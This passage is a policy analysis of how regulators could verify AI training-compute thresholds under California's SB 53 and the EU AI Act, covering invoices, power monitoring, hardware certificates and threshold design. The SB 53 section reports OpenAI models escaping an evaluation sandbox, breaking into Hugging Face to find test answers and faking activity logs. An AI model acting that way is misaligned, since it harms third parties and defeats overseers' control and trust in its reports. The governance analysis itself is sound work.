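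For ambiguous findings in general, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first request clarification. It would then investigate the part in doubt by applying its usual methods more intensively, and after that seek more intrusive access, such as letting inspectors read the developer's code. Baker and colleagues also list temporary shutdowns of computing clusters for extreme cases, but a dispute over a factor of two in one company's past training run would hardly justify a shutdown.

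A site inspection makes sense if the doubt is about the chips. Avellar and Grunewald would have inspectors check a random sample of serial numbers against the inventory and make sure the equipment works. In the invented case, the inventory, meter and bill already agree, so a visit would probably add less than a timed re-run.

### Evidence that shares a source

Suppose the authority makes three separate estimates, from the invoice, the chip inventory and the power meter. Each gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP with a standard deviation of 0.1. If it treats them as independent, the combined standard deviation falls to 0.058 and the probability that the model crossed the threshold rises to 92 percent.

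All three estimates use the same assumed utilization, so it would be a mistake to treat their errors as independent. If the assumption accounts for 0.08 of each standard deviation, the combined standard deviation is 0.087, and the probability is only 82 percent. Measuring utilization once would reduce the uncertainty more than collecting any number of invoices.

Some documents add no independent evidence because they share a source. For example, the developer's ledger, the provider's invoice and an auditor's summary may all derive from one billing system. Comparing them can reveal copying errors or an altered document, but an error in the billing system would appear in all three.

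Model-property estimates can have the same problem. If a checker reads the parameter count from the weights and multiplies it by the developer's stated number of tokens, the result is mostly the developer's own report in another form. Similarly, an estimate based on the company's chip supply isn't independent of the chip inventory. The checker should record the source of each input before combining the evidence.

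Tests of monitoring equipment show that checks sharing a source can fail together. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* describes a monitor that learns what permitted work looks like from a recording supplied by the operator. In one test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training. When the recording left out idle time, the problem was obvious because the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of declared idle time. But when the recording was corrupt, the monitor could miss hidden training and raise no alarm during declared work. A verifier would therefore be wrong to count the monitor and the operator's declaration as independent evidence, because the monitor relies on the operator's recording.

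Power measurements can also work without the operator's help. In April 2026, Ansari noted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that no published study had measured the false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) have since measured it on simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their method looks for the regular rhythm of training in a whole facility's power draw. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of runs with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Training may be harder to detect in a real data center, and detecting a run doesn't show how large it was. In the invented case, though, a detection would be separate evidence that the busy chips were training a model and not serving customers.

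### Testing whether the records are complete

Baker and colleagues borrow a distinction from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies nuclear agreements. A declaration has to be correct, meaning that everything in it is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. The timed re-run tests correctness, but it can't show whether the developer also trained the model on chips missing from the records.

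The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on particular facilities. Avellar and Grunewald write that this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. After that failure, the IAEA began to consider a much wider range of information about each state.

The model check is more useful here than its small weight suggests. The model reflects all the training that went into it, wherever that took place, and an estimate of training compute from its behavior doesn't depend on the developer's records. A very large gap between the estimate and the records would therefore suggest that some records are missing.

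However, the estimate indicates an omission only if it is far above the recorded total. With an error factor of ten for the model check and a standard deviation of 0.1 for the records, it has to be more than 10.3 times the recorded total to keep false alarms at 5 percent. In the invented case, the estimate would have to exceed 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. It is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so it does not indicate an omission. The next table shows how often the test would detect one.

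| Share of training compute missing from the records | Model check with an error factor of 3 | Model check with an error factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 25% | 12% |
| Three quarters | 62% | 25% |
| Nine tenths | 95% | 49% |
| 99 percent | Over 99% | 95% |

This check would probably miss a second provider that had supplied as many chip-hours as the first. It would be more likely to reveal that the authority had received only the bill for fine-tuning, not the one for pre-training. Getting the weights would improve the check a good deal, because it could reduce the error factor to about 3.

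If the estimate exceeds the limit, the authority should ask about other cloud providers, parent companies, earlier versions of the model and stages such as reinforcement learning. Re-running more of the logged work would only confirm the records it already has. The authority should also ask whether the developer used distillation, because an estimate based on capabilities could then be far too high even if no records are missing. A gap in the other direction might mean that the bill includes other projects.

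The developer still controls the model, so the check isn't fully independent of the developer. Baker and colleagues note that a dishonest company might recognize when someone is testing its public product and respond differently, though they add that this may be difficult.

Employees are another source of evidence outside the accounts. The authority could ask engineers separately which clusters they used and for how long, then compare their answers with the bills. On a large project, many people might know this. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors listed by OpenAI for GPT-4 and 529 listed by Meta for Llama 3. Interviews need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about an omission and whether they are willing to lie.

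### How published proposals layer their evidence

Most published proposals for verifying AI rules concern treaties, where the verifier may face a whole government. They combine evidence in different ways.

Scher and Thiergart propose that the verifier first locate the chips, then exclude data centers that couldn't support a large run, check what the remaining ones did, and finally show that too few chip-hours are left for a violation. Each step relies on the one before, so the later steps can't make up for a data center that the verifier missed at the start.

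Baker and colleagues instead describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Any one of them could in principle verify compliance by itself if fully developed. If three layers each caught a violation half the time and failed independently, at least one would catch it 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they always failed together. Every layer also has to cover both declared and undeclared computing, because a violator would use whichever was easier to hide.

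Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the policies in eight proposals, including both of these. A selection from their tables shows how common each kind of evidence is:

| Kind of evidence | Proposals that include it, of eight |
|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | 7 |
| Register of chip locations | 7 |
| Satellite images | 6 |
| Reports of compute use | 5 |
| Power monitoring | 5 |
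| Whistleblower protections | 5 |
| Verification features built into chips | 4 |
| Re-running declared work | 3 |
| Financial intelligence | 2 |

None of their categories covers estimating training compute from a finished model. That makes sense for a treaty meant to stop a training run before it produces anything. A domestic authority usually starts with a product already on sale, and can demand the company's bills and question its staff. The invented case therefore relies on financial records, which few of the treaty proposals emphasize, and uses the model mainly to test for large omissions.

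Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that as the compute needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips is the first policy to stop working. Satellite surveillance is reliable for facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and may fail below that. A 90-day run at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP draws about 45 megawatts, while one at the European threshold of 10^25 draws about 4.5. A European authority therefore could not rely on satellites as much to confirm that a company had listed all its sites, and would need more evidence of other kinds.

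Much of the technical research focuses on sites the verifier already knows about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster as raw evidence of what its chips did, but treats undeclared computing resources as out of scope. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying computing workloads, verifying a model's properties and proving how a model was trained as separate research problems. An investigator has to combine all three, since a perfect log of a cluster is of little use unless it can be linked to the model in question.

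### Could hardware certificates replace outside estimates?

Some researchers would prefer chips to record their work so that nobody has to infer it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. This processor would sign statements about the chip's work, and the system would combine the statements from all the chips into a single claim, such as that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP. The developer wouldn't have to reveal the exact total or any other technical details.

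A trustworthy certificate of this kind would answer most of the questions in the invented case. The authority wouldn't need to assume 40 percent utilization or time a re-run, because the certificate would show whether the total was under 10^26. Baker and colleagues make the same argument for certificates produced by the AI chips themselves. With other methods, investigators have to infer what the chips did from external measurements or from staff, which leaves room for error and evasion.

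The main objection is security, because a certificate is only as reliable as the hardware that signs it. Baker and colleagues think the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust. They cite Intel's report that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's technologies for protecting computations. Many hardware flaws can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but accept that early versions may have to compromise on security.

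A domestic regulator might accept weaker protection than a treaty between rivals would need. Ansari notes that H100s already have counters that track the operations they perform, and suggests using these in the near term where companies cooperate. But Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and the chip's own control software can access them, so they would offer little protection against a determined cheat. Billing records are also usable now, but purpose-built meters are not. Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach widespread use. If work had begun in 2026, they would be in widespread use sometime between about 2031 and 2034.

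Even secure certificates would cover only the chips that produce them. A model could have a valid certificate for 6 × 10^25 FLOP but have used another 6 × 10^25 FLOP on older chips that can't produce certificates. The certificate would also have to count compute the way the law does. The European rule, for instance, includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which may happen months earlier on another cluster. Certificates could therefore replace most estimates of how much work known chips did, but an authority would still need another way to check that no chips or stages were missing.

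## Writing threshold rules that the available checks can enforce

The precision an investigation needs depends partly on how legislators write the threshold. California is a useful first case because its 10^26 threshold has been partly blamed for a gap in the state's law that had other causes.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software between their test environment and the internet, and got out. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. They took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background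 paper for a hearing that August.

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that a deputy director of that office told the hearing this incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He seems to have meant the definition of an incident, not the amount of training compute. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, developers have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. The Assembly paper gives the financial threshold as $1 billion in damage. Mission Local also lists dangerously deceptive behavior by a model. That category comes closest to covering this incident, because the agents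 faked parts of their activity logs, but the behavior also has to happen outside an evaluation.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish gave a different explanation in December. He said that relying on the 10^26 line alone had left the incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That could be true only if the models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for either model, and McCandlish said that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data. Even if he is right, the compute line was at most a second reason. A line at 10^25 would not have made the incident reportable, because it killed or injured nobody and happened during an evaluation.

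If one of the models had taken 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, OpenAI would have been right to treat it as below the threshold, and a perfect check would only have confirmed this. Only a change in the law could make it cover such a model. If the model had taken 2 × 10^26 FLOP and OpenAI had treated it as below the threshold, the law would already have applied, and better verification could have exposed the mistake.

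No published evidence suggests that OpenAI misstated its compute, but California would have trouble noticing if a company did. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The Attorney General has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and his own suspicions. At the August hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

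### The state's review and Anthropic's proposal

Governor Gavin Newsom responded to the summer's incidents by convening four outside experts, and the state published the resulting review on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends:

- baseline standards that the state sets for all AI companies;
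- independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment;
- broader incident reporting;
- containment plans, with a state power to order an emergency shutdown;
- a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

*Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature from January to put the recommendations into effect.

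The governor's list doesn't include a new compute figure. In a separate yearly review, the California Department of Technology considers whether to change the figure, and it must weigh verifiability as well as how early and how simply a developer can tell whether the law covers it.

Broader incident reporting wouldn't need a compute threshold. An authority can establish that a model broke into another company's systems without knowing how the developer trained it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI has asked for roughly this kind of rule. It wants SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information.

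Anthropic supported a threshold of 10^26 FLOP as a starting point when SB 53 was before the legislature, but since June 2026 it has proposed covering large developers' models from 10^25 FLOP. According to IT之家, McCandlish argues that many recent gains in capability came from better algorithms, so a 10^26 threshold can miss strong models. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

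A federal bill that Anthropic drafted also uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that it would eventually cover much smaller companies, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported in October. He later said the threshold is about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP he associates with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

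### A lower line

Lowering the threshold makes the largest models easier to classify. Suppose an authority accepts a 5 percent chance of flagging an honest developer whose model is exactly at the threshold. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the authority would flag a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP 9, 13 or 27 percent of the time, using estimates with error factors of 31, 10 and 3 respectively. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, it would flag the same model 42, 69 or over 99 percent of the time.

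But a model at 1.2 × 10^25 is then as hard to classify as one at 1.2 × 10^26 before, and more models are near the lower line. Kumar and Manning's forecasts imply more than twice as many models between one and ten times the lower line as between one and ten times the higher one. Company records also become less useful for ruling out a hidden run, because a run at the lower line needs only a tenth of the chip-hours.

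Lowering the threshold therefore mostly changes which models are contested. The argument for lowering it has to rest on which models the law ought to cover, and a threshold chosen on that basis would need regular revision. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about 15 months of progress.

### A reporting band below the line

A legislature could keep its main threshold at 10^26 operations and require developers of models between 10^25 and 10^26 to report only the models' training compute. This information would be useful because, as the California Legislature found in SB 53, models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

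The band reduces the precision a check needs against developers that file nothing. To stay silent, a developer at 1.1 × 10^26 has to pretend that its model took less than a tenth of the compute it actually used, whereas without the band it would only have to understate the amount slightly. A check with an error factor of 3 would flag the larger understatement about 96 percent of the time.

The width of the band can be based on the check's error factor. For 95 percent detection, the bottom of the band has to be the main line divided by the square of that factor. That is about 1.1 × 10^25 for an error factor of 3, but 10^24 for a factor of 10, which would require many more developers to file. There will also be disputes at the bottom of the band, but they matter less, because an honest developer at 9 × 10^24 that receives a letter by mistake only has to supply one number, which it probably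 already has.

The band is much less effective against small understatements. A developer at 1.5 × 10^26 can report 9 × 10^25 and avoid the heavier duties, and a check with an error factor of 3 would catch this only about 19 percent of the time. The authority would at least have a specific statement that bills or a whistleblower could contradict, whereas California now gets no statement from such a developer.

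### Chip-hour records

A duty to keep and produce chip-hour records improves precision more than any change to the threshold. Estimates from such records have a standard deviation of about 0.1 orders of magnitude, so an authority could flag models estimated at 1.5 times the threshold or more and catch 95 percent of those whose true compute is 2.1 times the threshold. If it also measured utilization in a timed re-run, these multiples would fall to about 1.1 and 1.3. For an API estimate with an error factor of 10, the multiples are 10 and 100.

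To be useful, the records should list, for each model:

- the type of chip, the number of chip-hours and the number format;
- every provider and site;
- the jobs that contributed to the model, including reinforcement learning and synthetic data;
- measured utilization, with and without recomputation;
- the number of training steps and tokens per step, with saved checkpoints at known intervals.

The duty has to begin well below the compute threshold. Otherwise a developer that wrongly places itself under the threshold would also escape the duty to keep the evidence. A spending figure would be a convenient starting point. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, used a figure of more than $10 million of computing, at the average market price, for fine-tuned models. At $2 per chip-hour, $10 million buys 5 million chip-hours,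 or about 7 × 10^24 FLOP on H100s at 40 percent utilization.

California's SB 1047 also offers a precedent for keeping documents, since it would have required developers to keep unredacted audit reports for as long as a model was available plus five years, and to give the Attorney General access on request. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the bill also placed duties on computing providers, whereas SB 53 covers only developers. A duty on providers would give an authority a second copy of the computing invoices from someone other than the company under investigation, at least when the developer rents its chips.

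Keeping records is less of a burden than the independent audits that legislators removed from SB 53 in 2025 in response to opposition, according to a California Assembly analysis. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, which public bodies then check. Record-keeping also fits this approach.

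Records can omit a provider, so the authority still needs the model check. Records also don't settle which operations count, but the legislature can easily fix that. If California's statute said whether recomputation counts, it would remove a possible difference of a third in the operation count, which no investigation can resolve.

### What a presumption can do

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more compute than the threshold has high-impact capabilities. Under Article 52, the provider can try to rebut this presumption by submitting arguments with its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the provider has to meet the duties for systemic-risk models.

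The Commission still has to establish how much compute the provider used. If it can't, it can designate the model using other criteria in the Act, such as parameter count, benchmark results and the number of business users. A provider therefore can't escape the stricter duties just because nobody can prove its training compute.

A legislature could also let the authority presume that a model is above the compute threshold if an outside estimate puts it there and the developer produces no adequate records. The developer would then have to prove otherwise. The authority could rely on a much less precise estimate under this rule, because the developer, who can measure compute most easily, would have to supply the measurement.

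The presumption could wrongly count honest developers as over the threshold. If a compute estimate is unbiased but has an error factor of 10, a developer that used half the threshold amount would be estimated above the threshold 31 percent of the time. A company with good logs could rebut the estimate in days, but one that had deleted its logs might be unable to. The presumption would therefore be unfair without a duty to keep records, or if it applied to models trained before that duty began.

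The legislature would also have to say which estimates are good enough. Estimates from the weights, or from a provider's bills, would be much safer to rely on than estimates from benchmark scores.

### Triggers based on size and spending

Annual revenue is far easier to verify than training compute because accountants already audit it. Most of the requirements in California's SB 53 apply only to companies that have both more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The revenue test exempts small companies from these requirements, but it doesn't make training compute any easier to verify for large ones.

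A law that replaced the compute test with a revenue test wouldn't need to measure revenue very precisely, since hardly anyone disputes whether the leading laboratories make more than $500 million. But revenue doesn't identify a model, so a supermarket chain could meet the test, and a new laboratory with billions from investors and few customers could fail it.

The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists several measures to deal with this: a valuation above $10 billion where AI is a substantial part of the business, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development, more than 500 employees in AI work, and training compute above 10^26. It adds a separate requirement about capability. The measure of capital raised would cover the laboratory without customers. But some of the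 measures require new judgments, such as what counts as AI research and which employees work on it, and companies could contest those instead.

A spending trigger can also miss large models. At $2 per chip-hour, a 10^26 FLOP training run costs about $140 million, so a company could do three in a year and stay under a $500 million trigger if it spent little on anything else.

SB 1047 valued compute at the average market price of cloud computing, so the legal amount depended on chip-hours and a price anyone could look up. An investigator would not have needed the company's contract, and utilization and recomputation would not have affected the cost. This kind of trigger comes closest to what the available records measure. But the same money buys more compute each time chips improve, so $10 million covers a larger run every year. The investigator would also still have to decide which chip-hours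 belong to which model.

Threshold rules work best when they use a developer's size to determine who has to keep records, and training compute to determine which of those developers' models carry further duties. Anthropic's proposal roughly does this by combining a lower compute threshold with a condition that the developer be large. That condition would address much of Sacks's complaint about smaller companies if the final bill kept it.

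### Capability triggers

A capability trigger applies when a model passes a test, such as completing a simulated cyberattack, so no one has to estimate compute. It also treats efficient and wasteful developers alike, which makes sense if the law is meant to regulate what models can do.

Disputes would then be about the test, because the status of a model that scores close to the cutoff would still be uncertain. But the authority controls the test and can reduce the error by running more tests. It can't reduce the error in its estimate of a token count that the developer keeps secret in the same way.

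Timing is the larger weakness. A developer can calculate its planned compute before training starts but can't know the test result, so a capability trigger is poorly suited to the early determination that California's review has to consider. A test of public products would also have missed one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident, because it was unreleased. The November review recommends independent testing throughout development, which would close that gap if the tester had access to internal models.

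### Can a first filter tolerate error?

Heim and Koessler give the best-known defense of an imprecise threshold in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, so they propose using the threshold as a first filter and using later evaluations to help decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. A harmless model that crosses the threshold can then be cleared at the evaluation stage.

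The argument is persuasive about the gap between compute and risk, but less so about the gap between a model's true compute and what an authority can establish. A second stage evaluates only the models that reach it, so it can correct a false alarm but cannot catch a model whose developer successfully understated its compute.

Small errors in compute also matter more when duties and penalties depend directly on the number. In California, a developer that crosses the threshold takes on publication duties without any evaluation first, and a large developer that fails to publish faces civil penalties. The threshold determines the developer's legal position there, so the reply to Heim and Koessler succeeds against SB 53 as written. In Europe it succeeds only in part, because a provider can contest the classification and the Commission can designate a model that the threshold did not capture.

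Legislators could make the filter argument hold by attaching only light duties to the compute threshold. If developers who crossed it only had to report a compute figure, keep records and give a tester access, a twofold error in that figure would rarely do much harm. More demanding duties could then depend on the test results.

### What an outside estimate can prove

The chance that a model exceeds the threshold depends on how far the estimate is above the threshold, how accurate the method is, and how common large models are. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of about ten times as many models above 10^23 FLOP as above 10^25, so the number fell about threefold with each tenfold increase in compute. Assuming this rate holds and estimates are unbiased, the next table shows what multiple of the threshold an estimate must be for a given chance that the model exceeds it.

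| Evidence | One chance in four | More likely than not | 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and a guessed token count, error factor of 3 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| API estimate, error factor of 10 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 27 |
| Speculative estimate, error factor of 31 | 2.2 | 8.8 | 270 |
| Chip-hour records, standard deviation of 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

These multiples are minimums for a model whose developer has filed nothing. Most developers with a model over a threshold presumably file as the law requires, so a model without a filing is more likely to be under the threshold.

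An authority needs little proof to ask a company for its training-compute figure and an explanation. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that an agency can investigate merely on suspicion that someone is breaking the law. An API estimate right at the threshold implies a one in four chance of a violation, which is more than enough for suspicion. The practical limit is how many honest companies the authority is willing to bother.

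**An audit** costs the developer more and exposes its secrets, so the authority could reasonably require that a violation be more likely than not before ordering one, even if the law requires less. An API estimate meets that standard at 2.7 times the threshold. The estimate in the invented case was three times the threshold, which gives a probability of about 53 percent. Speculative estimates would almost never qualify, and benchmark estimates should not qualify unless the authority has a recent reference model from the same developer.

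**A fine** based on an API estimate at three times the line would probably fail in practice, even though the estimate might seem to meet the usual standard in American civil cases. The developer's lawyers would ask how often the method is wrong, and the error ranges mostly come from the estimators' own judgment or from tests on open models. The developer could also respond with its actual records. For 95 percent confidence that a model crossed the American line, the API estimate would have to be 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP, more than any model is known to have used. A weights-based estimate has a better chance. For Llama 3.1 405B, it would be 5.3 times the European threshold, above the 3.8 in the table.

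Under the AI Act, the Commission can also fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently. An estimate of compute can't show either, whereas internal records might show what the company knew when it filed. But the Act also allows fines for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The Commission could therefore punish a false answer about chip-hours without proving that the model crossed 10^25. A duty to keep records would have the same advantage in California, since the Attorney General wouldn't need to estimate anything to prove that a company had failed to keep them.
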